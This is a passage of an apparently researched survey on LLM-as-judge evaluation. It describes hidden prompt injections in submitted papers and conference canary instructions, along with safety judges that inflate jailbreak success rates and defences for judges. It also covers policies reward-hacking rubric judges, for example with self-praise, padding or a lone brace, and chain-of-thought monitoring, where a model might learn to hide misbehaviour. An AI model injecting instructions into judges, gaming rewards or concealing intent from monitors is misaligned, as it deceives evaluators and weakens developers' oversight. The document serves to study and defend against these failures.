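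Conference rules are now more explicit, but they differ. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt at prompt injection and allows the organisers to reject every submission by the same author, even if some co-authors did not know about the attempt. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) treats a hidden instruction as collusion if it leads a language model to write a positive review. ICML's rule is easier to enforce because the organisers only have to find the instruction, not show that it worked.

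The organisers of ICML 2026 also used this technique. Some reviewers had agreed not to use language models at all. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper, asking any model that read it to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion.

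The phrases turned up in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 reviewers who had promised not to use a language model. A person checked each case, partly to make sure the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden text. The conference then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions. Agarwal and colleagues link these rejections to 398 reciprocal reviewers, who review in connection with their own submissions.

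In the organisers' preliminary tests, most of the leading current models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, so hiding text in a document still worked in 2026. The instruction was only to include two harmless phrases, though, and a model might follow it but ignore an instruction to praise a bad paper.

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, hid similar instructions in the papers it sent out in 2026, after banning reviewers from uploading them to chatbots. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer found one in a paper, which he at first rejected because he thought its authors were cheating. He changed his mind after finding hidden text in a second paper. The organisers have told reviewers who notice the instructions not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who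 doesn't ask might still blame the authors.

A conference can also use an AI reviewer openly. Lin reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave every paper at its 2026 conference an AI-generated review alongside the human ones. These AI reviews contain no scores, so a manipulated one can't directly raise a paper's average score, though it could still influence the people who read it.

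### Judges that measure safety

Developers also use LLM judges to test whether a model can be made to produce harmful content. Testers send the model harmful requests, often disguised, and a judge labels each answer as harmful or harmless. The attack success rate is usually the share of requests for which the judge flags at least one answer. Although the testers are attacking the model rather than the judge, the successes they count can include harmless answers that the judge wrongly flagged.

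*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), published in March, compared such judges with people. The researchers put 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, to four open models, both directly and with several published attack methods. One judge screened the answers, and people labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged. They counted an answer as harmful if it at least partly complied with the request, even if the information in it was wrong. Only 1,437 of the flagged answers, or 22%, met that standard. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.)

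The researchers then tested four specialised safety judges on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. Their average accuracy was 57% in the paper's text and 53% in a figure caption. Changing the cut-off for harmful answers wouldn't have helped much. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful answer higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

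The paper attributes these failures to distribution shift, which occurs when developers use a judge on answers unlike those they validated it on. The new answers may be distorted by an attack, come from a different model, or concern subtler harms such as propaganda. The change in accuracy depended on how these factors were combined. HarmBench's own judge correctly classified only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to undisguised requests, but 58% of Gemma 3 27B's.

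These figures describe hard cases. People labelled only answers that one judge had already flagged, which left out most of the obvious refusals. Suppose a test produces 1,000 answers, of which 900 are plain refusals that the judge always gets right. If it is right about 55% of the other 100, its overall accuracy is 95.5%. The selection also makes it difficult to attribute the judges' errors to the attacks alone, since Llama's answers to undisguised requests were among the hardest to judge.

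Even rare errors by the judge can greatly inflate an attack's measured success rate, because one flagged answer is enough to count as a success. The best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63% after 1,000 harmless answers and nearly 100% after 10,000. The attack would then be recorded as a success even though the model never produced anything harmful.

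The researchers correct for this by multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. With a precision of 30%, a reported success rate of 90% becomes 27%. In one of the paper's comparisons, best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. A published ranking of attacks, or a claim that a new one is stronger, may therefore partly reflect how many false alarms each attack produces.

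The correction can also be too large. If each flagged answer has a 30% chance of being harmful and a request has five of them, the chance that at least one is harmful is 83%, assuming independence. It also can't account for harmful answers that the first judge missed, because nobody labelled those. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

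They also offer a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests that the judges assessed most accurately, which raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%. This gives cleaner measurements but leaves out the harms that judges are worst at recognising. The four judges are older safety classifiers, one of them built on Llama 2, so current general-purpose models might do better.

### Defences and their limits

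Attackers can change their methods once they know about a defence, so tests with a fixed attack tend to overstate how well the defence works. An attacker can adapt to the judge alone by revising a text until the verdict changes. It is a harder test if the attacker also adapts to the defence, by looking for a text that changes the verdict and gets past the defence too.

Developers can defend a judge with almost no extra computation by separating its instructions from the text it assesses. They can put the instructions in the system message, which many models learn to prioritise, mark the judged text as material to assess, and tell the judge to ignore any instructions inside it. However, the model still receives everything as one sequence. The evidence that this defence helps is indirect. Al Masoud and colleagues report that the choice of prompt template alone changed judges' robustness by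 up to 40 percentage points, but this doesn't show that any template would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

Cleaning the input can remove a manipulation before the judge reads it. For papers, Lin recommends comparing the text extracted from the file with the text that character recognition finds in an image of the page. Words that appear only in the extracted text are probably hidden. This method requires processing every page twice, and it won't detect instructions written in visible text.

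Other filters look for commands or improbable wording. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a wording filter with an F1 score of 0.70 to 0.82, where 1 would mean no missed attacks and no false alarms. But when researchers designed manipulated text to read naturally, wording filters and a known-answer check missed between 40% and 100% of cases. In another comparison, splitting the text into different tokens was one of the more effective defences, but it made judges less accurate on unmanipulated texts. Using a second language model as a detector also worked fairly well, though it required a lot of computing power.

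*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) tested three filters against an attack that adapts to the judge. Each filter missed a significant share of the attacks. Combining defences helped but did not solve the problem.

A known-answer check gives the judge a small extra task, such as repeating a code word after reading the text. If the judge fails, the text may have diverted it. The check can require an additional request for each text, and it misses manipulation that changes the verdict without disrupting the extra task.

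Developers can also mix in answer pairs for which they already know the correct verdict. This may reveal a damaged judge or a bad rubric, though someone has to label the pairs. But the rubric experiment in the survey tested this defence adaptively. The researchers looked for rubric changes that would leave the benchmark results intact, and they found some. The known pairs therefore need to come from the task the judge will do, and outsiders shouldn't be able to see them. Even then, they won't expose a judge that someone has trained to give wrong verdicts only when a text contains a particular trigger.

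A reference answer helps a judge reject a persuasive falsehood, but somebody has to write it. It also works only if the judge compares it with the submitted answer. Al Masoud and colleagues describe judges that gave credit to empty answers, apparently because they solved the problem themselves and paid too little attention to the submission. Training a judge on such answers labelled as wrong nearly eliminated the error. A list of known bad answers would not be enough, because researchers could keep finding new ones. The MT-Bench results on reference answers came from ordinary submissions, so they don't show how well the method resists an attacker.

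The defence with the best reported results is a panel of different models. In experiments that Al Masoud and colleagues summarise, attackers evaded individual defences 32% to 67% of the time, while panels of seven different models reduced the attacks' success rate to as little as 10% to 19%. The experiments included an attack that adapted to the judge, but an attacker who knows which models are on the panel could prepare a text designed to fool all of them.

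A panel of seven judges needs seven times as many model calls as a single judge, and it helps only if most of its members resist the attack. If an attack fools each judge 60% of the time, independently, it fools a majority 71% of the time, so the panel is worse than a single judge. Shared errors weaken panels further. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimous but wrong on several kinds of request.

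Human spot checks can catch manipulations that no filter was designed to find, but they are expensive and easily miss isolated cases. If people check a random 5% of verdicts, they have a 5% chance of seeing a manipulated text if there is only one, and a 64% chance of seeing at least one if there are 20. Checking surprising verdicts and leaderboard winners first would use the time better. The experiments described here don't test spot checks against an attacker who adapts to them.

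The people doing the checks also need to see exactly what the judge received, since a hidden instruction doesn't show on the printed page. They should check the verdicts a rubric produces as well as its wording, because independent evaluators in the rubric experiment rated the manipulated versions higher in quality than the originals.

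## What happens when a model is trained against a judge

Training against a judge rewards a policy for the judge's mistakes as well as for good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

judge score = true quality + bias + noise.

A judge's score combines the answer's quality, bias and noise. Bias is error that correlates with a feature of the answer, such as its length, and noise is error with no pattern. Training acts only on the total score, so it raises whichever part is easiest to raise. For example, a small model can learn to end every answer with a sentence praising its own accuracy much sooner than it can learn medicine.

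### A judge that is right on average

Suppose a policy writes three kinds of answer, and the judge slightly underrates the thorough ones and badly overrates the boastful ones.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 65% | 6 | 6 |
| Thorough | 30% | 7 | 6.5 |
| Boastful | 5% | 5 | 8 |

True quality and the judge's score both average 6.25, so the judge's average error is zero. Suppose the developer uses best-of-n sampling, with the judge picking one of n answers. With four answers, the judge's average score rises to 6.69 and true quality to 6.45, because most sets of four contain a thorough answer and no boastful one. With 16 answers, the judge's score rises to 7.34 but true quality falls to 5.88, which is worse than not selecting at all. With 64, the judge's score reaches 7.94 and true quality falls to 5.08, a decline that checking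 the judge's average error beforehand would not have predicted.

Noise alone has a milder effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score made up of true quality and independent noise, both following a bell curve. The share of a rise in the score that reflects better quality is then, on average,

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

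If the two variances are equal, half of the measured improvement is real. Under these assumptions, the score overstates the improvement, but quality never falls. If quality does fall, either the noise doesn't fit the assumptions or the judge also has a systematic error.

### The over-optimisation curves

Measuring the fall with human annotators would have taken a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on these labels, and optimised a policy against each one. They then used the large model to measure each policy's true reward.

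Their results fit two formulas. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, then

best-of-n: true reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − b·log d).

The starting model has a reward of zero. The parameter *a* sets how quickly the reward rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The researchers estimated *a* and *b* separately for each method.

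The best-of-n formula expands to ad − bd², which has a slope of a − 2bd. Setting the slope to zero shows that the true reward peaks at a²/(4b), when d = a/(2b). The whole gain is gone at d = a/b, twice as far from the start. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so the best n is about 147. For reinforcement learning, the same method puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), though Gao and colleagues caution that their formula probably fails very close to the start.

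"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" based its best-of-n formula on data with n up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels led to a higher true reward, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, and its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy as a smaller one's.

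The standard training objective includes a penalty for drift. This penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but the true reward at any given distance was the same with or without it. Stopping training early would have had the same effect. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

These experiments used GPT-3 models, so the values of a and b are out of date, but later work has found curves of the same shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, when GPT-4's judgments are used as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

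Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified case in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve:

gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Comparisons can identify only the best of the answers they cover, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If p is one half and K is large enough not to matter, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and raises the limit by only 41%. The practical advice is to let K grow in line with the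 logarithm of M, since a policy that moves further from its starting point is exploiting errors in the reward model.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and found that the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. The rule assumes that labels differ from the true reward only by random noise. If a biased LLM judge supplies the labels, a reward model trained on more of them learns the judge's bias more precisely.

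### A weak judge and a strong one

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues published the most detailed study of training a model with rewards from an LLM judge that uses a rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three reference judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

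Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. Their exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, weighted by points, that all three reference judges rejected. With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, the rate showed no upward trend and stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained with the weak judge on the medical questions, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

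The rate may partly reflect inconsistent grading. If a judge credits a criterion at one check, rejects it at the next and credits it again later, each credit counts as new. Once real improvements run out, these reversals make up a larger share of new credits, even if the policy has stopped changing. The reference judges' scores avoid this problem. In the medical run with the weak judge, the reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising almost to the end. Training with the weak judge therefore improved the policy, but the weak judge's scores did not show when to stop training.

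HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, showed the same pattern. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the drop as losing 25% of the gain, though their figures give 19%. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

The researchers sorted 53,447 false credits into three groups, using GPT-5.4 to describe each error and a smaller model to classify it. In 36.0% of cases, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a requirement, such as warning against putting ice on a burn but not butter. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer only implied. For example, an answer that mentions that burns can become infected might earn the points for explaining when to see a doctor. In the other 29.4%, it accepted something related but different,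 such as advice to "keep the burn cool" when the requirement was to cool it under running water. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training.

The reference judges are models too, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared all five judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. Their measure, macro-F1, averages accuracy on passes and fails so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate; 100 is perfect. The reference judges scored 79.4 to 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B about 80, and GPT-4o-mini 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The weak judge was only 4 to 6 points behind the strong one on these ordinary answers, which is little indication of the sevenfold difference in false credits during training.

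The comparison also makes the strong judge's exploitation rate harder to interpret. GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the reference judges did, so when it disagrees with the reference judges, they may be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because a credit counts as exploitation only if all three reference judges reject it, but the rates are a lower bound only if unanimous rejections are always right. Judges from different companies can share errors, and these three agreed with one another on at least 95% of criteria. Each setting also had only one training run, so the results don't show how much the rates would vary between runs.

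### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical policy they had trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, the three reference judges preferred the trained policy to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%.

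The judges without a rubric also rated each answer on seven-point scales. Training raised completeness from 4.56 to 5.63, but conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80, factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00, and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The likely cause is how the rubrics distribute their points. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and unwanted-content criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it might mislead or bore the reader.

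Longer answers also contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. When the policy met more inclusion criteria on a given prompt, the number of false claims tended to rise, but their share of all claims didn't. The policy may therefore have become wordier without becoming less accurate per claim, though a patient who reads the whole answer still sees more errors.

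HealthBench can't show whether the trained policy is better, because inclusion criteria also carry 76.1% of its weight. The rising scores show that the policy learned to satisfy a second set of rubrics, which may have the same gap. The judges without a rubric aren't neutral either. Their prompt told them to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one, and Lukassen and colleagues found that current judges penalize padding even when told to ignore length. The drop in conciseness is so large that some of it is surely real, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't ask people to compare the answers.

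### Planting a bias to watch it spread

In ordinary training, many biases act at once and true quality is unknown, so it is hard to tell when reward hacking starts or which bias causes it. Wang and colleagues therefore added a known bias to the reward. One judge scored the answer normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer contained a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular layout. They trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, with each bias on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions.

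The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations. On health questions, it took 68 steps to start exploiting blessings and 460 to start exploiting self-praise. Exploitation began sooner when good answers already tended to contain the feature. The researchers measured this tendency over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio:

odds that a good answer has the feature / odds that a bad answer has it.

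If 20% of good answers and 10% of bad ones contain a word, the odds ratio is (0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9) = 2.25. A policy learning to write better answers will then also learn to use the word more often. For self-praise, the ratio was about 0.55, so learning the task initially worked against the bias. Six cases are too few to establish a general law, but the explanation is plausible.

Once exploitation began, its spread depended on how easily the model could produce the feature. Qwen3-4B could write in the rewarded layout only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the layout spread most slowly. Changing the size of the bonus barely affected how fast exploitation spread.

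The biased reward made the models worse at the tasks they were being trained for. On HealthBench, the policy that learned self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by an LLM judge, the policy that learned self-praise on the instruction dataset scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without the bonus. A team that used only Arena-Hard would therefore have chosen the worse policy. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also gives higher scores to the same habits.

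### Predicting which weakness comes first

Testing a judge with bad answers shows what it will accept, but a policy can't exploit an error that it never triggers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share that contain the pattern × chance that the judge accepts it.

If a model generates 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time produces about 3.1 false rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of them and fools the judge 90% of the time produces about 1.2. The model should learn the first pattern sooner, although the second would look more dangerous in a test of the judge alone.

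Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with seven judges, which compared each answer with the correct one. Some judges still accepted an answer that consisted only of an opening brace or the words "Thought process:". In all 12 main runs where the policy learned to exploit the judge, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six of them.

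A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. One judge was a version of another, fine-tuned to check answers. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but the fine-tuned judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

All of the exploitation happened on hard problems, which follows from how GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer's score is about 2.5 standard deviations above the group's average. If it accepts six, each of them is only about 0.5 above. GRPO therefore reinforces a trick much more strongly when every honest attempt fails.

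Lyu and colleagues set up these experiments so that exploitation would appear in a short run. The starting policy almost never wrote such patterns on its own (19 times in about 175,000 answers), so they added the patterns to its fine-tuning data. The policy was also small, and training had no penalty for drift. The method predicts only the first pattern, and in several runs another with a higher acceptance rate later replaced it. Blocking a known pattern has limited value because the policy can switch to another. When the researchers added a rule that rejected one pattern in each of four runs, the policy found another every time, and exposure correctly predicted the new pattern in three of them.

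### Noticing it during training

If developers have no reliable outside judge, they can look in the policy itself for signs that training has stopped helping. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure called the self-internalisation gap. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each test prompt, then calculate how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them, and when it stops shrinking, training has probably stopped helping. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the reference score peaked.

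The same test shows that the training achieved little. When the starting model was given the medical rubrics, the reference judges scored it 0.75, about twice the best score that the policy trained with the weak judge reached without the rubrics. The starting model could already follow the rubrics as instructions, though a real user wouldn't supply one.

Wang and colleagues built an LLM agent that reads the training logs, compares early and late answers, and looks for features that became more common as scores rose. It had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not to which part of a score came from the planted bonus. Across their six cases, the best version's estimate of when exploitation began differed from the researchers' by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. Every log contained reward hacking,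 so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Reducing reward hacking and what it costs

A rubric normally stays the same throughout training, so a shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns points at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the target less stable by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

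In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged Qwen3 models during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them every 20 steps as a reference judge. With all the criteria kept, the largest model's reference score on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, peaked at 67.5% and fell to about 46% by step 600. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8% and fell to about 53%. Over the last 200 steps, dropping criteria raised the average from 50.4% to 57.4%. On difficult HealthBench questions, the gain was 2 points.

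Dropout therefore slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Saving the model at its peak would have worked better, since the best checkpoint without dropout scored about 10 points above the late average with dropout. But finding the peak requires a reference judge, whereas dropout needs no extra judging. Dropout also can't make up for a missing criterion. If every criterion rewards adding material, a policy that pads its answers will do well on any random half of the criteria.

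Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout further. If three criteria ask for clear language and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit, which raised the reference score even more at the same dropout rate.

The researchers argue that a biased reference judge couldn't explain the decline, because a fixed bias would shift its whole curve up or down without changing the shape. But a bias can grow as the policy changes. For example, a reference judge that penalizes padding will give lower scores as answers get longer, even if readers don't mind. The researchers acknowledge that the curves alone can't rule this out, and they also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly credited.

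Another approach is to repair the rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model tries to write a bad answer that earns full marks. For a question about the capital of France, such an answer might name Paris but place it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the flaw, another model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

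Repair raised the rubrics' accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 70.1% to 77.1%, averaged over nine test sets. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. However, the same small Gemini model did the attacking, reviewing and repairing, so a flaw it can't detect will stay in the rubric. The attacks are also guesses about what a policy might do, and the exposure experiments suggest that this varies between policies.

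Using expensive judges only for periodic checks costs much less than using one for training. In each medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge graded about a million answers, 16 per prompt in each of five passes through the data. Having three reference judges grade answers to 300 test prompts at 20 points during training adds 18,000 gradings. If each of those costs 20 times as much as a training grading, the checks add about 36% to the judging bill, whereas training with such an expensive judge would multiply the bill by 20.

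| Measure | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger training judge | A higher price for every answer in training | Can't penalise what the rubric omits |
| Periodic reference judges | About 36% more in the example above | May share the training judge's errors |
| Self-internalisation gap | Ten answers per test prompt at each check, with no judging | Measures progress towards the rubric, including its gaps |
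| Exposure audit | 4,000 sampled answers, plus tests of the judge on each pattern | Covers only patterns that someone has thought of |
| Rubric dropout | None | Slows the decline without stopping it |
| Rubric repair | Up to seven rounds of model calls per prompt, before training | Misses flaws that the repairing models can't see |

Dropout is cheap enough to try in any run with long rubrics. If a team can pay for only one measure, periodic reference checks are probably the best value, because they can reveal a decline that nobody predicted. The judges in these checks should also grade some answers without the rubric, or they will miss the problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found even with a strong training judge.

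### What the judge may read

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers have to decide whether the training judge may read it. Reading it could help the judge detect a policy that cheated to reach a good-looking answer. But the reasoning would then affect the reward, and the policy could learn to write reasoning that the judge scores highly while still cheating.

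*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a chain of thought may reveal things that training discourages a model from showing in its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. A separate monitor can read the reasoning and flag suspicious cases, so developers can block the answer or look more closely. This works best if training hasn't rewarded the model for making its reasoning look innocent.

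In September 2026, OpenAI stated that it hides the chain of thought from automated graders during training. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses training runs for recent OpenAI models in which this separation failed and LLM graders accidentally scored the reasoning. OpenAI presented evidence that the mistake hadn't made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

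Hiding the reasoning doesn't isolate it completely, because training on the answer changes the same parameters that produce the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as deception. It reports that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't appear to reduce monitorability much, and that models which reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A developer can therefore sometimes get similar performance from a smaller model that reasons for longer and is easier to monitor, though each answer takes more computation.

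Keeping the monitor's verdicts out of the reward doesn't remove all pressure on the reasoning. If developers discard every training run that the monitor flags and try again, they will eventually keep a run that passes, either because the policy behaves well or because it misbehaves without revealing this in its reasoning. This selection puts much less pressure on the reasoning than rewarding each answer based on the verdicts, but the pressure grows with the number of attempts.

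## Correcting a judge with a small set of human labels

Human labels can reveal mistakes that a comparison between two judges would miss because both make them. Even a few hundred labels can help a developer decide whether to use a judge and correct its average score. If people label a random sample of the items the judge has scored, the developer can estimate the error in that average and subtract it.

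### Measuring the error and subtracting it

Suppose a judge compares a new model with an old one on 10,000 prompts and gives the new model a win rate of 58%. People and the judge both compare the models on another 400 prompts, drawn at random from the same source. On these, the judge gives the new model 57% and people give it 51%. The judge overestimates the win rate by 6 points, so the corrected win rate is 58 − 6 = 52%.

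Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference (PPI):

corrected average = judge's average on the large set + average of (human label − judge's label) on the labelled set.

The subtraction works even if nobody knows why the judge is wrong. The judge may favor long answers, answers from its own model family or whichever answer comes second. The subtraction removes the combined effect of these biases on the average, but it doesn't correct individual verdicts.

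The corrected figure is also less certain than it looks. The judge's 10,000 verdicts alone would give a 95% interval of about 57% to 59%, which is narrow but centred on a biased estimate. The 400 human labels alone would give 51%, plus or minus 4.9 points. If the judge agrees with people on 85% of the labelled pairs, the corrected win rate is 52%, plus or minus 3.9 points. That range includes 50%, so the developer still can't tell whether the new model is better than the old one.

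The correction is needed even when the judge's agreement rate is high. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a fairly accurate judge can rank models in exactly the wrong order. If a yes/no test is marked using the answers of a model that is right 84% of the time, a copy of that model scores 100%, while a perfect model scores 84% because it loses a point wherever the judge is wrong. Among models that get right everything the judge gets right, those that also correctly answer more of the questions it gets wrong receive lower scores. More generally, a judge with an agreement rate of 85% can give an average that is up to 15 points too high or too low.

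### How many human labels a judge saves

The correction above trusts the judge's verdicts fully. A weight, λ, lets the developer trust them less:

estimate = human average on the labelled set + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the labelled set).

In the example, the estimate is 51 + λ × (58 − 57), where λ is the weight given to the judge's labels. A weight of 1 gives the 52% above, and at 0 the judge's labels have no effect. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's labels match the human ones. With 85% agreement, it is about 0.68 here, which gives an estimate of 51.7%.

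With the best weight and unlimited judge labels, each human label is worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels used without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. If people and the judge each pick either side half the time, ρ is 2 × agreement − 1, which is also Cohen's kappa. The table shows the gain for such balanced verdicts.

| Agreement | ρ | Gain with λ = 1 | Gain with the best λ | Human labels needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
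|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 750 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 1.67 | 1.96 | 510 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.50 | 2.78 | 360 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 5.00 | 5.26 | 190 |

At 75% agreement, the unweighted correction is no better than using human labels alone, and below that it is worse. With the best weight, the correction is never worse than human labels alone, but developers have to estimate that weight from the same small sample.

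Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can beat the weighted version of prediction-powered inference (PPI) when labels are yes or no and people label a random sample. Running the judge on more items doesn't remove this limit, because the estimate of the judge's error still depends on the human labels. In earlier studies they review, the gain from PPI rarely exceeded a factor of 1.5. A nearly identical method from 2018 improved efficiency by only about 10% with the automatic text metrics of the time.

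Judge labels also cost money. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* gives prices of 67 cents for a human label and 6 cents for an AI label, so 1,000 human labels cost $670. If the judge agrees with humans 85% of the time, the cheapest mix with the same precision is about 660 human labels and 2,160 judge labels, for about $570. That saves 15%, compared with the 49% in the table. Judges have become much cheaper since then, which brings the saving closer to 49%.

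### The factor-of-two limit

Developers most need cheap evaluation for new models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that in this situation a judge can at most double the value of the human labels. Their theorem assumes that

0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ score,

where the score is the share of the new model's answers that are truly good, and agreement is how often the judge's verdict on those answers is correct. It follows that ρ² is at most one half, so the gain is at most 2.

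Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right and 200 wrong. A judge with 80% agreement makes 200 mistakes, as many as the model. If all its mistakes are accepting wrong answers, it accepts everything, and the developer learns nothing from its verdicts. The judge is most useful if it rejects all 200 wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 200 right ones. It then accepts 600 answers, all of them right, and rejects 400, of which half are right. The developer would learn nothing new from human labels on the accepted answers, but each rejected answer would still have an even chance of being right.

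The variance of a yes/no label is the chance of a yes times the chance of a no. Without the judge, this is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With the judge, only the labels in the 40% it rejects are still uncertain. Half of those labels are yes, so the variance falls to 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1. The judge therefore reduces the variance by a factor of 0.16 / 0.1 = 1.6.

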